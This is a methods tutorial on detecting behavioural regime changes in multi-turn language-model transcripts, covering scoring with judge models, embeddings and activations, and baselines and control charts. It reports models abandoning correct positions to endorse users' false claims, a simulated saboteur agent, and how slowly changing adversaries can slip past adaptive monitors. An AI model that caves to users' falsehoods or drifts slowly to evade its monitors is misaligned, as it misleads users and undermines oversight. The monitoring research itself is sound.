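# Statistical Methods for Detecting Behavioral Regime Changes in Multi-Turn Model Transcripts

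## What a behavioral regime change is

A language model can behave one way early in a conversation and another way later, even though the same software runs throughout. It may correct a user's mistake for ten turns and then start agreeing with it, or refuse a kind of request that it answered earlier. Statisticians have developed methods since the 1950s for finding such shifts in a sequence of measurements, at first for quality control in factories. Researchers have only recently applied these methods to conversations.

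*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One language model played a stubborn user who believed that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, and another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered. DeepSeek's first reply correctly explained that stoplights detect a car's metal electromagnetically. It held that position at full strength at turn 9, but endorsed the weight-sensor claim at turn 12. We can't tell from this run whether its behavior had shifted by then or turn 12 was a one-off, because the protocol ends a conversation at the first full endorsement.

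A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. In the transcript of an AI agent, which acts through software tools, a turn is one step. To study a behavior, an analyst gives every turn a score for that behavior. Tang and colleagues used a judge model (a language model that grades another model's replies) to score replies from 0, for asserting the false position, to 4, for firmly holding the correct one. A cruder scale has two values, 1 if the reply endorses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation's *score series* is the resulting sequence of numbers or labels.

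A *behavioral regime* is a stretch of turns over which the distribution of a behavior, given its context, stays roughly the same. A *change point* is the turn after which that distribution differs. *Drift* is a gradual change in the distribution over many turns, with no single change point. Behavior can still vary from turn to turn within a regime. For example, a model in a regime with an endorsement rate of 0.2 will endorse a false claim in about two of every ten turns.

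### The formal problem

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes language model monitoring in the terms of this older statistical work. It is an invited discussion piece without experiments, so it offers a way to pose the problem but no evidence about how well any detector works.

Xie records each completed interaction as $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$: the prompt or context, the model's response, and any feedback from the user or a tool that follows. The history up to that point is $H_t = (X_1, \dots, X_t)$. Users react to what they have just read, so the next prompt depends on the history as well, and it makes little sense to treat the responses as independent draws. Xie instead describes each response by its distribution given everything before it,

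$$R_t \mid (P_t, H_{t-1}) \sim Q_t(\cdot \mid P_t, H_{t-1}).$$

Whole transcripts are too rich to monitor directly. The analyst therefore computes a score from each interaction and its past, $S_t = \phi_t(X_t, H_{t-1})$, and works with the series $S_1, S_2, \dots$ from then on. In the simplest model the scores follow a distribution $F_0$ up to some unknown turn $\kappa$ and a different distribution $F_1$ afterwards. The change may also never come. A monitoring procedure then amounts to an alarm time

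$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : W_t(S_1, \dots, S_t) > b\},$$

where $W_t$ is some running summary of the evidence for a change and $b$ is a threshold. The alarm at turn $t$ may depend only on scores up to turn $t$. Statisticians call a time with this property a stopping time.

Xie has in mind a deployed system that many people query over months, while its users, its document sources and the model itself change. The same notation fits a single conversation, but detection is harder there because a conversation is short. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates the theory with a change at observation 500, whereas SPINE's conversations stop at turn 25.

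### Why the context belongs in the definition

Suppose a model gets 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones. A user asks eight easy questions and two hard ones in the first ten turns, then two easy and eight hard in the next ten. The expected error rate rises from 18% to 42%. Someone looking only at the scores would see errors more than double, although the model handles each kind of question as it did at the start.

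For this reason, Xie argues that the relevant change for language models may be in the conditional distribution of the score given the past, not in its overall distribution. Research on concept drift (changes over time in the data a prediction system receives) has long made the same distinction. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls a change in the inputs, $P(X)$, "virtual" drift and a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, $P(y \mid X)$, "real" drift. By these definitions, the run of hard questions is virtual drift.

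Experimenters can sometimes design a study to separate the two. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares eight models on the same tasks given in a single turn and spread over several. Spreading a task out lowered mean accuracy by 36.3 percentage points, and since the task was the same, its difficulty can't explain the loss. When the user also proposed a change to the task and then accepted it, accuracy fell by another 5.55 points. The revised task doesn't seem to have been harder, because the models did about equally well on the original and revised versions when each was given in a single turn.

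Whether a regime change can occur within a conversation depends on what the analyst conditions on. A language model with fixed weights and sampling settings is a single function from the text so far to a distribution over replies, and that function is the same at every turn. If the analyst conditions on the complete history, a regime change is therefore impossible by definition unless someone swaps the model. But the distribution can change if the analyst conditions only on a coarser description of the context, $C_t$, such as the kind of request and its difficulty. A regime is then a stretch of turns over which the distribution of $S_t$ given $C_t$ stays constant.

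The analyst's choice of $C_t$ partly determines what counts as a change. If $C_t$ omits difficulty, a run of hard questions looks like a shift. If it includes the user's accumulated pressure, the stoplight collapse may no longer count as a change, because it is then treated as what this model tends to do after eleven rounds of pushback. An analyst who wants to know whether users are getting worse answers late in a conversation should leave pressure out, while one who wants to know whether the model now gives in to pressure more easily should include it.

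### Four shapes of change

The simplest shape is an *abrupt* change, where, for example, the endorsement rate is 0.2 up to some turn and 0.7 from the next turn on. Most of the classical theory assumes this shape. The stoplight run would also have this shape if the endorsement at turn 12 had persisted.

In a *gradual* change, the rate climbs over many turns. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) splits this into two kinds. In one, the old and new patterns alternate while the new one becomes more common, and in the other, the process passes through intermediate states. If each turn is scored 0 or 1 and turns are independent, the two kinds are indistinguishable, so the word "drift" can cover both. For example, a model that equally mixes a 0.2 regime and a 0.7 regime endorses false claims at a rate of 0.45, and so does a model halfway up a smooth slope between them.

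Drift need not keep growing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured at each turn how far a model's distribution over next words lay from that of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation history. The gap fluctuated around a stable level, contrary to the common intuition that it keeps growing. In the simulated customer-service conversations, it stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones, which looks more like a constant offset than continuing drift. The conversations were short (eight turns in one of the two set-ups), so the result is weak evidence about behavior at turn 100.

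A change can also be *temporary*, with the rate rising for a few turns and then returning to its earlier level. Tang and colleagues found that models which resisted pressure better were also more likely to recover the correct position after a partial concession. Across 1,200 conversations, they counted 4,124 turns on which the strength of the model's position dropped. Each conversation could contain at most one collapse, so most of these drops did not end in collapse. The drops also did not reliably predict a later collapse. Temporary changes pose a separate problem for a detector, which has to raise the alarm before the episode ends.

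Finally, the unwanted behavior may be *present from the first turn*. Tang and colleagues call one version of this "turn-1 ignorance", in which the model's opening reply never states the correct position. On questions with a false premise, this happened for 2 to 8 of 100 items with the four commercial models, and for 37 with two small open models. Such a series has no change point because its early turns look just like its late ones, so an analyst who uses the opening of each conversation as the baseline for the rest will find nothing wrong. The analyst can detect the behavior only by comparing the conversation with others or with a known correct answer.

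### Changes between model versions

A model can also behave differently on two dates because its provider has changed something. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) poses this as a test of whether the model's parameters are the same at two times, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$. Within a conversation, the parameters normally stay fixed while the history grows. The two problems require different data. An analyst can compare versions by sending identical prompts on both dates, but cannot compare turn 12 with turn 1 this way, because the input at turn 12 includes the eleven earlier turns.

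A behavioral regime change and a version change can be confused in practice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their own models and describes unannounced changes to model weights, system prompts, safety classifiers and request routing. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. The paper's list of possible changes includes replacing one model with another mid-session, which would put a version change inside a single transcript. Recording the dated model identifier with every turn helps but can't rule this out, because none of the nine providers disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request.

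### Alarms, delays and two kinds of detection

*Offline detection* locates changes once the whole transcript is available. *Online detection* decides after each turn whether to raise an alarm, using the turns so far. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) uses the same division and describes the offline task as cutting a series into segments whose boundaries are the change points. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no change has happened. The *detection delay* is the number of turns between a change and the alarm for it, so if behavior changes after turn 10 and the alarm comes at turn 13, the delay is three turns.

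Detecting changes sooner means raising more false alarms. In the survey's example with the change at observation 500, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. Xie and colleagues run these data through CUSUM, a detector that adds up evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch a change sooner, but on these data it causes a false alarm at observation 112. A delay of 60 observations is too long for a conversation of 20 turns, so detection there depends on much larger shifts.

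### A transcript to work with

The methods are easiest to compare on one small series. The following transcript is invented. It has 20 turns, and each score is 1 if the reply endorses a false claim by the user and 0 otherwise:

| Turns | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 11–20 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 |

The endorsement rate is 0.2 in turns 1 to 10 and 0.7 in turns 11 to 20. The shift looks obvious here because the first row ends at turn 10. Someone reading the transcript would see no such break, and the cleanest-looking cut is after turn 11, with 2 endorsements in the first 11 turns and 7 in the last 9.

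Chance can also produce a gap of this size. If the nine endorsements in the series were scattered at random over the 20 turns, the two halves would differ by five or more about 7% of the time. That figure assumes the cut at turn 10 was fixed in advance. A reader who picks the cut after seeing the scores has many more chances to find a large gap.

Even trained people do this badly. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, asked five doctoral-level behavior analysts to judge 1,024 simulated graphs, each with three or five points before a treatment began and five or ten after. The experts were right on 63% to 74% of the graphs. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 62.5%, since 640 of the graphs contained a real change. Two experts agreed with each other on 75% of graphs on average, and the expert with the fewest false positives also missed the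 most real changes. The experts knew where any change would occur, which a transcript reader doesn't. The simulated changes also ranged from one to five standard deviations, while the shift in the invented series is only about 1.2. However, the experts had to judge whether the change would demonstrate an effect of the treatment if it were repeated, which is a stricter question than whether anything changed.

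Intuitive errors also follow a pattern. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) showed 30 people sequences of ten red or blue signals. The source began in a "red" regime and could switch once to a "blue" one. Participants knew how likely a switch was and how strongly each color pointed to its regime, but they still overreacted when switches were rare and signals weak, and underreacted when switches were common and signals clear. On average, they treated a 1% chance of a switch per signal as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. So if real shifts are rare and scores are noisy, people skimming transcripts will probably see too many shifts. It's less clear which way they would err on the invented series, because a 1 is 3.5 times as likely at the later rate as at the earlier one, which is near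 the middle of the range the study tested.

An analyst first scores the turns and estimates what scores to expect if nothing has changed. The analyst then searches finished transcripts for change points, or sets an alarm with a suitable threshold for conversations still in progress. Hidden-state models and comparisons across many conversations build on these methods. Finally, the analyst checks whether the user or the scorer changed instead of the model, and whether people who read the transcripts agree with the detector.

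## Turning a transcript into a series of scores

A detector can only find changes that affect the scores. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an example from their company's food-ordering agent. A judge model gave each conversation a pass or fail on understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. Across 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of which described faults in handling the cart or the order confirmation. The rubric had no category for these faults, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A detector running on the brand-voice scores could not have distinguished a mishandled order from a wrong tone.

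The first step is therefore to decide which behavior matters, and only then how to score it. The main options differ in the access they need and in what they cost:

| Score | Access needed | Work per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or string match | Text of the reply | Almost none |
| Judge rating | Text, plus a second model | One judge call, which costs more if it includes earlier turns |
| Embedding distance | Text, plus an embedding model | One embedding, plus an extra answer if the analyst uses test questions |
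| Divergence between token probabilities | Probabilities from both models | One pass of the reference model over the reply |
| Projection of activations | The model's weights | One dot product, after an expensive one-time set-up |

### Rules and string matches

A rule computes the score directly from the text, for instance 1 if a reply exceeds a word limit and 0 otherwise, so anyone who applies it gets the same number. One task from Dongre and colleagues set requirements that a rule can check: each reply had to contain exactly three bullet points and stay within a set length. In one example with a range of 100 to 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118, 170, 160 and 125 words over four turns, the last after a reminder. Scoring 1 for each reply outside the range gives the series 0, 1, 1, 0.

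Rules work for faults visible in the text of a single reply. According to Zhang and colleagues, a text pattern can catch an answer in the wrong language or an invented statistic in a recognizable format. It won't catch an agent that loses track of which order "confirm my order" refers to, because that fault is visible only when turns are compared.

Rules also depend on wording. A refusal detector that searches for "I can't help" misses "Let's talk about something else" and counts "I can't help but admire your plan". If a model changes its stock phrases halfway through a conversation, the series will jump even though the refusal rate hasn't changed.

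### Judge ratings

Most behaviors have no usable scoring rule, so the analyst uses a judge model. The judge's prompt describes the behavior, defines each value on the scale, and includes the reply, usually with the user's message. The judge returns a number or a label. This is the most flexible kind of score, and it needs only the text. It typically fails when something other than the behavior, such as the length of the reply, affects the judge's output. A later part of this section covers how to limit this problem.

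### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The simplest drift score compares each reply with an early one:

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_0) = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_0}{\lVert e_t \rVert \, \lVert e_0 \rVert},$$

where $e_0$ is the embedding of the early reply and $e_t$ that of the reply at turn $t$. The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way and can't exceed 2. Its weakness is that replies also move apart when the user changes the subject. An answer about taxes is far from an answer about travel, however steady the model's behavior.

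Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, avoid this problem by asking the same questions throughout. They studied models playing a client with an assigned persona, such as an 18-year-old student, in conversation with another model. Beforehand, the client model answered three questions: what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. It answered them again at set turns, and the drift score for each question is the cosine distance between the new answer and the original one. The reference $e_0$ is the answer given before the conversation, so it can't already contain drift.

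Luo and Laban summarized each conversation by the area under its drift curve. They used this measure to compare two formats for the model's conversation history, one with standard role labels and one relabeled from the model's point of view as "self" and "partner". The test covered three conversations for each of 50 personas, with at most 20 messages per conversation. Relabeling reduced drift significantly in eight of nine combinations of model and question. The largest standardized effect was for GPT-4o-mini on the stress question, where drift fell by 0.042, or three quarters of a standard deviation.

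The area shows how much drift a conversation contained but not when it happened. A conversation with a drift of 0.1 at each of 20 turns has an area of about 2, and so does one with no drift for ten turns and a drift of 0.2 at each of the next ten. Only the second has a change point. The area is therefore useful for comparing conversations, but finding change points requires the turn-by-turn series.

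Even with fixed questions, a small edit can reverse or falsify a claim without moving its embedding much. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) gives the example of "boils at 100°C" and "boils at 90°C", where the shared words dominate the representation. Embedding distance is therefore better suited to detecting shifts in persona or style than shifts in factual accuracy.

### Divergence between token probabilities

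If the analyst can read the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the score can be their distance from a reference model's, as in the drift study by Dongre and colleagues. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution and $p_t$ the reference model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the tested model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.51, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so an analyst has to fix the direction in advance.

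This score detects changes in probability that haven't yet altered the text. However, many commercial services return token probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none at all, and models with different vocabularies are hard to compare. Dongre and colleagues also note that a reference model other than GPT-4.1 could give different values. Worse, the two models can shift together. If the same user pressure leads both to endorse a false claim, the divergence may stay near zero throughout.

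### Projections of internal activations

With access to the model's weights, an analyst can score its internal state instead of its text. At every token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors, and projecting a reply's average activation vector onto that direction gives one score per turn.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a direction for how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. They did this for three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role, which makes 1,200 replies for each role. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model had fully taken on the role. The researchers averaged the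 activations over the tokens of those replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for 1,200 replies in the model's default character. The axis is the default vector minus the mean of the role vectors,

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}, \qquad s_t = \frac{\bar{h}_t \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average activation over the reply at turn $t$, taken from a middle layer. A high score means that the model is close to its usual assistant character.

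They then measured this score in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other models taking turns as the user. The scores stayed within the usual assistant range in conversations about coding and writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

Much of this movement may come from what the user has just said. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the score high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience lowered it. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an insider-trading broker and returned to the assistant range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. A falling score in a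 therapy conversation therefore doesn't show that the model has entered a lasting new regime, because the user may be sending more emotional messages.

The score is also only a proxy for behavior. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The correlation between the first-turn score and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, so the score explained 15% to 27% of the variance. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. An analyst who cares about harmful answers should score those too and treat the projection as a possible early sign.

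### Scoring the conversation or a copy of it

The analyst can score the replies that the user received or put fixed test questions to a copy of the conversation. In the second method, the analyst copies the history after turn $t$, adds the question, records the answer and discards the copy, so the real conversation is unaffected. Luo and Laban did this with a separate call to the same model. If they had asked the questions in the real conversation, the model's answers about its persona would have become part of the history and might have reinforced the persona.

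Copies hold the question constant, so harder questions late in the conversation can't be mistaken for a change in the model. They also let researchers sample, say, 20 answers from the same point, which gives an estimated rate for that turn instead of a single score of 0 or 1. When Lu and colleagues followed the insider-trading conversation with a request for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the sampled replies, which a single reply could not have shown. In the stoplight conversation, sampling turn 12 repeatedly would have helped show whether the endorsement was a fluke.

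However, test questions measure answers that no user received. They can also stand out, as a question about personal values would in the middle of a tax discussion. If the model recognizes the question as a test, it may answer in its default manner, and the score will not reflect a shift that the user can see. Resampling the reply to the user's actual message doesn't look like a test, but the question then changes from turn to turn. Neither approach works on archived transcripts if the model is no longer available, and copying an agent's session is risky if its actions have effects outside the conversation.

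### What to show the judge

A judge that gets only the current reply can't detect contradictions with earlier ones. Shil and Samui compared the same GPT-4o judge with and without the conversation history. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, its turn scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 with the history and 0.57 without it. On the shorter conversations of MT-Bench, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. The judge should get no turns after the one it is grading, because a collapse at turn 12 could affect its score for turn 8 and make the change appear too early.

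However, including earlier turns in the judge's prompt can correlate its errors across turns. If the judge misinterprets a passage at turn 5, that passage is still in its prompt at turns 6 and 7, and it may make the same mistake again. A run of such errors looks just like a short regime. This makes them more harmful than an error that affects every turn equally, which shifts the whole series but leaves a change visible.

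The judge's prompt should not include earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, with and without a note giving a previous score, which was a random number below 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the note was present, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings were 0.7 points lower. In a separate classification task, notes with a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of otherwise correct judgments to that label. In a score series, this anchoring would probably make a sudden change look smaller and later than it was.

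Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to fail on the same items. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of items.

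### Choosing the scale

A binary score is easy to define and model, but it discards everything short of the threshold. A score that recorded only full endorsements would have missed most of the drops in position that Tang and colleagues counted on their graded scale.

A coarse scale can work better than a finer one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 people and six models to rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed with the people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. On open-ended tasks, the same model also gave inconsistent ratings across scales, even after rescaling. Changing the scale partway through a project can therefore create an apparent shift that no simple conversion will remove.

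A moderate decline may also not show if nearly every turn gets top marks. In Shil and Samui's test of six models, a judge gave average conversation scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1, although some conversations contained planned contradictions and changes of topic. Rewriting the rubric so that ordinary replies score near the middle leaves room for change in both directions.

### Reply length and formatting

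Replies often get longer or shorter as a conversation goes on, and many judges respond to length itself. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. Four of the five responded more strongly to formatting than to length, favoring text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. These judges chose between two answers, so the effect on ratings of single replies may differ.

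An analyst can check for this by taking a sample of replies that people have also rated and regressing the judge's score minus the human score on reply length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates the check on simulated ratings with a built-in length bias. The fitted slope was 0.23 scale points per standard deviation of length, and the paper's earlier reliability checks had all missed the bias. At that slope, replies that shrink by two standard deviations over a conversation would lose almost half a point even if their quality stayed the same.

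The analyst can then either tell the judge to ignore length or include length in the statistical model. But if the analyst suspects that the language model has become curt, length is part of the behavior, and adjusting for it would remove the change the analyst is looking for.

### Several behaviors and missing turns

A judge can rate accuracy, warmth and refusal in a single call, which saves money. But this can produce a halo effect, in which the judge's impression of one quality affects its ratings of the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in models grading essays on several competencies. In a score series, a drop in warmth could lower the accuracy score on the same turn even if accuracy hadn't changed. Rating each behavior in a separate call reduces the problem but multiplies the cost. Each additional series also adds another chance of a false alarm.

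Some turns have no meaningful score. A model can't endorse a false claim if the user doesn't make one, and scoring such turns 0 mixes the user's behavior with the model's. Suppose the user makes a false claim in eight of the first ten turns and in four of the last ten, and the model endorses half of the claims in each set. If the other turns count as 0, the endorsement rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Marking them as missing keeps it at 0.5. The analyst should keep the original turn numbers so that the timeline still shows the gaps between scored turns.

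Scores also go missing when a judge returns something other than a valid rating. In the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, 27% of the comparison sets for Llama 3.2 3B had incomplete results, while none did for GPT-4.1. If long or unusual replies cause most of these failures, the missing scores may be for the turns where behavior changed.

Whole conversations drop out too, because some end sooner than others. An average at turn 15 covers only the conversations that lasted that long, and these may have differed from the shorter ones from the start. Lu and colleagues left out turn positions with fewer than ten conversations, which removes the noisiest averages but not this selection effect.

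### How judge error shrinks a shift

Even an unbiased-looking judge makes mistakes, and random mistakes pull the early and late rates toward each other. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of a behavior, and let the judge have *sensitivity* $q_1$ (the share of true cases it labels 1) and *specificity* $q_0$ (the share of other replies it labels 0). The expected rate of 1s is then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

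The multiplier $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is called Youden's index. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the difference between two observed rates is $J$ times the difference between the true rates.

Take the invented transcript, with true rates of 0.2 and 0.7, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The index is 0.8, and the expected rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.26 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66.$$

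The shift falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the scores become noisier because both rates are now closer to 0.5. The analyst therefore needs about 75% more turns to estimate the shift with the same relative precision, and a 20-turn conversation may be too short to provide them.

Many judges do worse than this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested two judges on exam questions. Gemma 4 31B had an index of 0.64 when grading another model's math answers, which would reduce the same shift of 0.5 to 0.32. Mistral Large had an index of 0.09 when grading that model's biology answers, which would reduce the shift to less than 0.05.

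If the analyst knows the two error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it turns 0.26 back into 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labeled. The correction gives a less biased estimate of the size of a shift, but it doesn't make the shift easier to detect, because it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor, and uncertainty about the error rates adds more noise.

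It also assumes that the judge is equally accurate early and late in the conversation. Fiedler found that one judge's index on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, so accuracy can depend heavily on the replies being graded. Suppose a model endorses false claims at a steady rate of 0.5, but its later endorsements are subtler, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The expected score drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and a detector may falsely report an improvement.

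## Setting a baseline when normal behavior changes over a conversation

Scores can move over a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as harder questions or shorter replies. A detector with a fixed baseline will count this movement as a shift in behavior.

Suppose a model's replies normally become more informal as a conversation goes on. On a 0-to-4 informality scale, the mean rises steadily from 1.0 at turn 1 to 2.0 at turn 21, and the scores at any one turn have a standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 2.0 is average at turn 21, but it is two standard deviations above the turn-1 mean. If the turn-1 mean were used as the baseline, about half of all normal conversations would look at least that unusual at turn 21.

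### Comparing each score with an expected score

The usual solution is to give every turn its own expected score and to work with the standardized residual,

$$z_t = \frac{S_t - \hat\mu_t}{\hat\sigma_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the score at turn $t$, $\hat\mu_t$ is the score to expect at that turn and in that context if behavior hasn't shifted, and $\hat\sigma_t$ is the expected spread. In the example, the residual at turn 21 is 0 with the right baseline and 2 with the turn-1 baseline. Residuals also let the analyst use one alarm limit for every turn. *Increasing Robustness of Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Automatic Detection and Removal* applies this idea to brain recordings: it standardizes each value by the mean and spread of control data at the same time point, which keeps the limits constant.

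For scores of 0 or 1 with an expected rate $p_t$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$. At a rate of 0.2, an endorsement has a standardized residual of 2 and any other reply has one of −0.5. A fifth of turns with normal behavior therefore have a residual of 2, so limits based on the normal distribution don't work for single binary scores.

The hard part is estimating the baseline $\hat\mu_t$. The estimate can come from the conversation's own early turns, a moving window of recent turns, the average curve of similar conversations, the same model in a matched control context, or a second model given the same history.

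### The conversation's own early turns

A baseline from the start of the same conversation needs no other data and accounts for stable differences between conversations. Medical researchers use a similar method to monitor patients. *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes* sets personal limits for people with bipolar disorder from the mean and spread of each person's first eight consecutive weeks without an episode. It also tests universal limits, which use the average mean and spread across all participants.

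Using eight turns to set the baseline would take up 40% of a 20-turn conversation, but using fewer gives unreliable alarm limits. A common rule raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If scores are normally distributed and the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation, 0.27% of ordinary scores trigger a false alarm. If the analyst has to estimate both from five turns, the false alarm rate is 5.2%.

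With binary scores, the limits can be useless. The invented transcript begins 0 0 0 1 0. These scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the upper limit is 1.54, which no score can reach. If the analyst had used only the first three turns, the standard deviation would have been zero and the endorsement at turn 4 would have raised an alarm.

Early turns also don't show how scores normally change later. In the informality example, the first five turns average 1.1, so a normal score at turn 21 looks 1.8 spreads too high.

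### A moving window

A moving window replaces the early turns with the most recent ones. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two approaches. A control chart raises an alarm when a score leaves the interval

$$\hat\mu_t \pm k\,\hat\sigma_t,$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from a set of reference observations. The fixed version always uses the same early observations, and the adaptive version uses the last $w$ observations before $t$.

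The researchers simulated five agents that answered questions from stored memories and learned new answers by asking each other. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed during the simulation. At each iteration, the researchers summarized the whole group's behavior as a single number. Fixed limits based on iterations 100 to 300 produced repeated alarms afterwards, although the agents were only learning the changed answers. Limits based on the most recent 200 iterations followed the change and avoided most of these alarms.

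The researchers then added a saboteur, an agent that sometimes gave a canned phrase instead of an answer from iteration 400 on. The probability of this rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 iterations, the adaptive chart clearly detected it. When it took 800, the chart's limits shifted along with the group's behavior and the chart mostly gave no alarm, even though the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level.

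This follows because adding a constant to every score in the window and to the current score leaves the residual unchanged. Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, permanent shift, an adaptive chart's chance of an alarm can be raised for only the next $w$ observations. After that, the window contains only shifted scores, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false alarm rate. The proof assumes that scores are independent and identically distributed before and after the shift.

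A baseline taken from recent turns can miss slow drift, as the informality example shows. The mean rises by 0.05 per turn, and a window of the last five turns is centered three turns back, so the current mean is always 0.15, or 0.3 spreads, above the window's mean. The gap would be the same in a conversation whose scores should stay flat but instead climb at this rate, even though they would have risen two full spreads by turn 21.

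Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor that accepts all legitimate change will miss some adversaries who change slowly enough, but they prove this only for the adaptive chart. In conversations, a moving window can detect abrupt changes but is a poor choice for detecting drift, so the analyst needs some baseline that the conversation under test can't change.

### The average curve of similar conversations

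Other conversations can provide the baseline. Qiu and Xiang (2014), in *Univariate dynamic screening system*, developed a method for spotting individuals whose measurements over time depart from those of well-functioning individuals. The analyst first estimates how the mean and spread change over time in a well-functioning group, then uses these estimates to standardize each new individual's measurements and runs a CUSUM detector on the residuals. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) adapts the method to sunspot counts, whose normal level also changes over time.

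For transcripts, the group would be conversations with the same model on similar tasks. In the informality example, the average curve gives the correct expected score of 2.0 at turn 21. Even a simple average at each turn will do if there are enough conversations. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) points out that the method can monitor a series that has no normal period of its own. This is an advantage over a baseline from early turns when, for example, a conversation contains false endorsements from the first reply.

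The same paper lists as a weakness that the analyst must know from the start which series are normal. If one in five of the conversations treated as normal has already shifted upward by 1.0, the average rises by 0.2 and the spread grows from 0.5 to 0.64. A new shift of 1.0 then has an expected residual of 1.25 instead of 2. If every conversation drifts in the same way, the drift becomes part of the average curve, and no conversation looks unusual.

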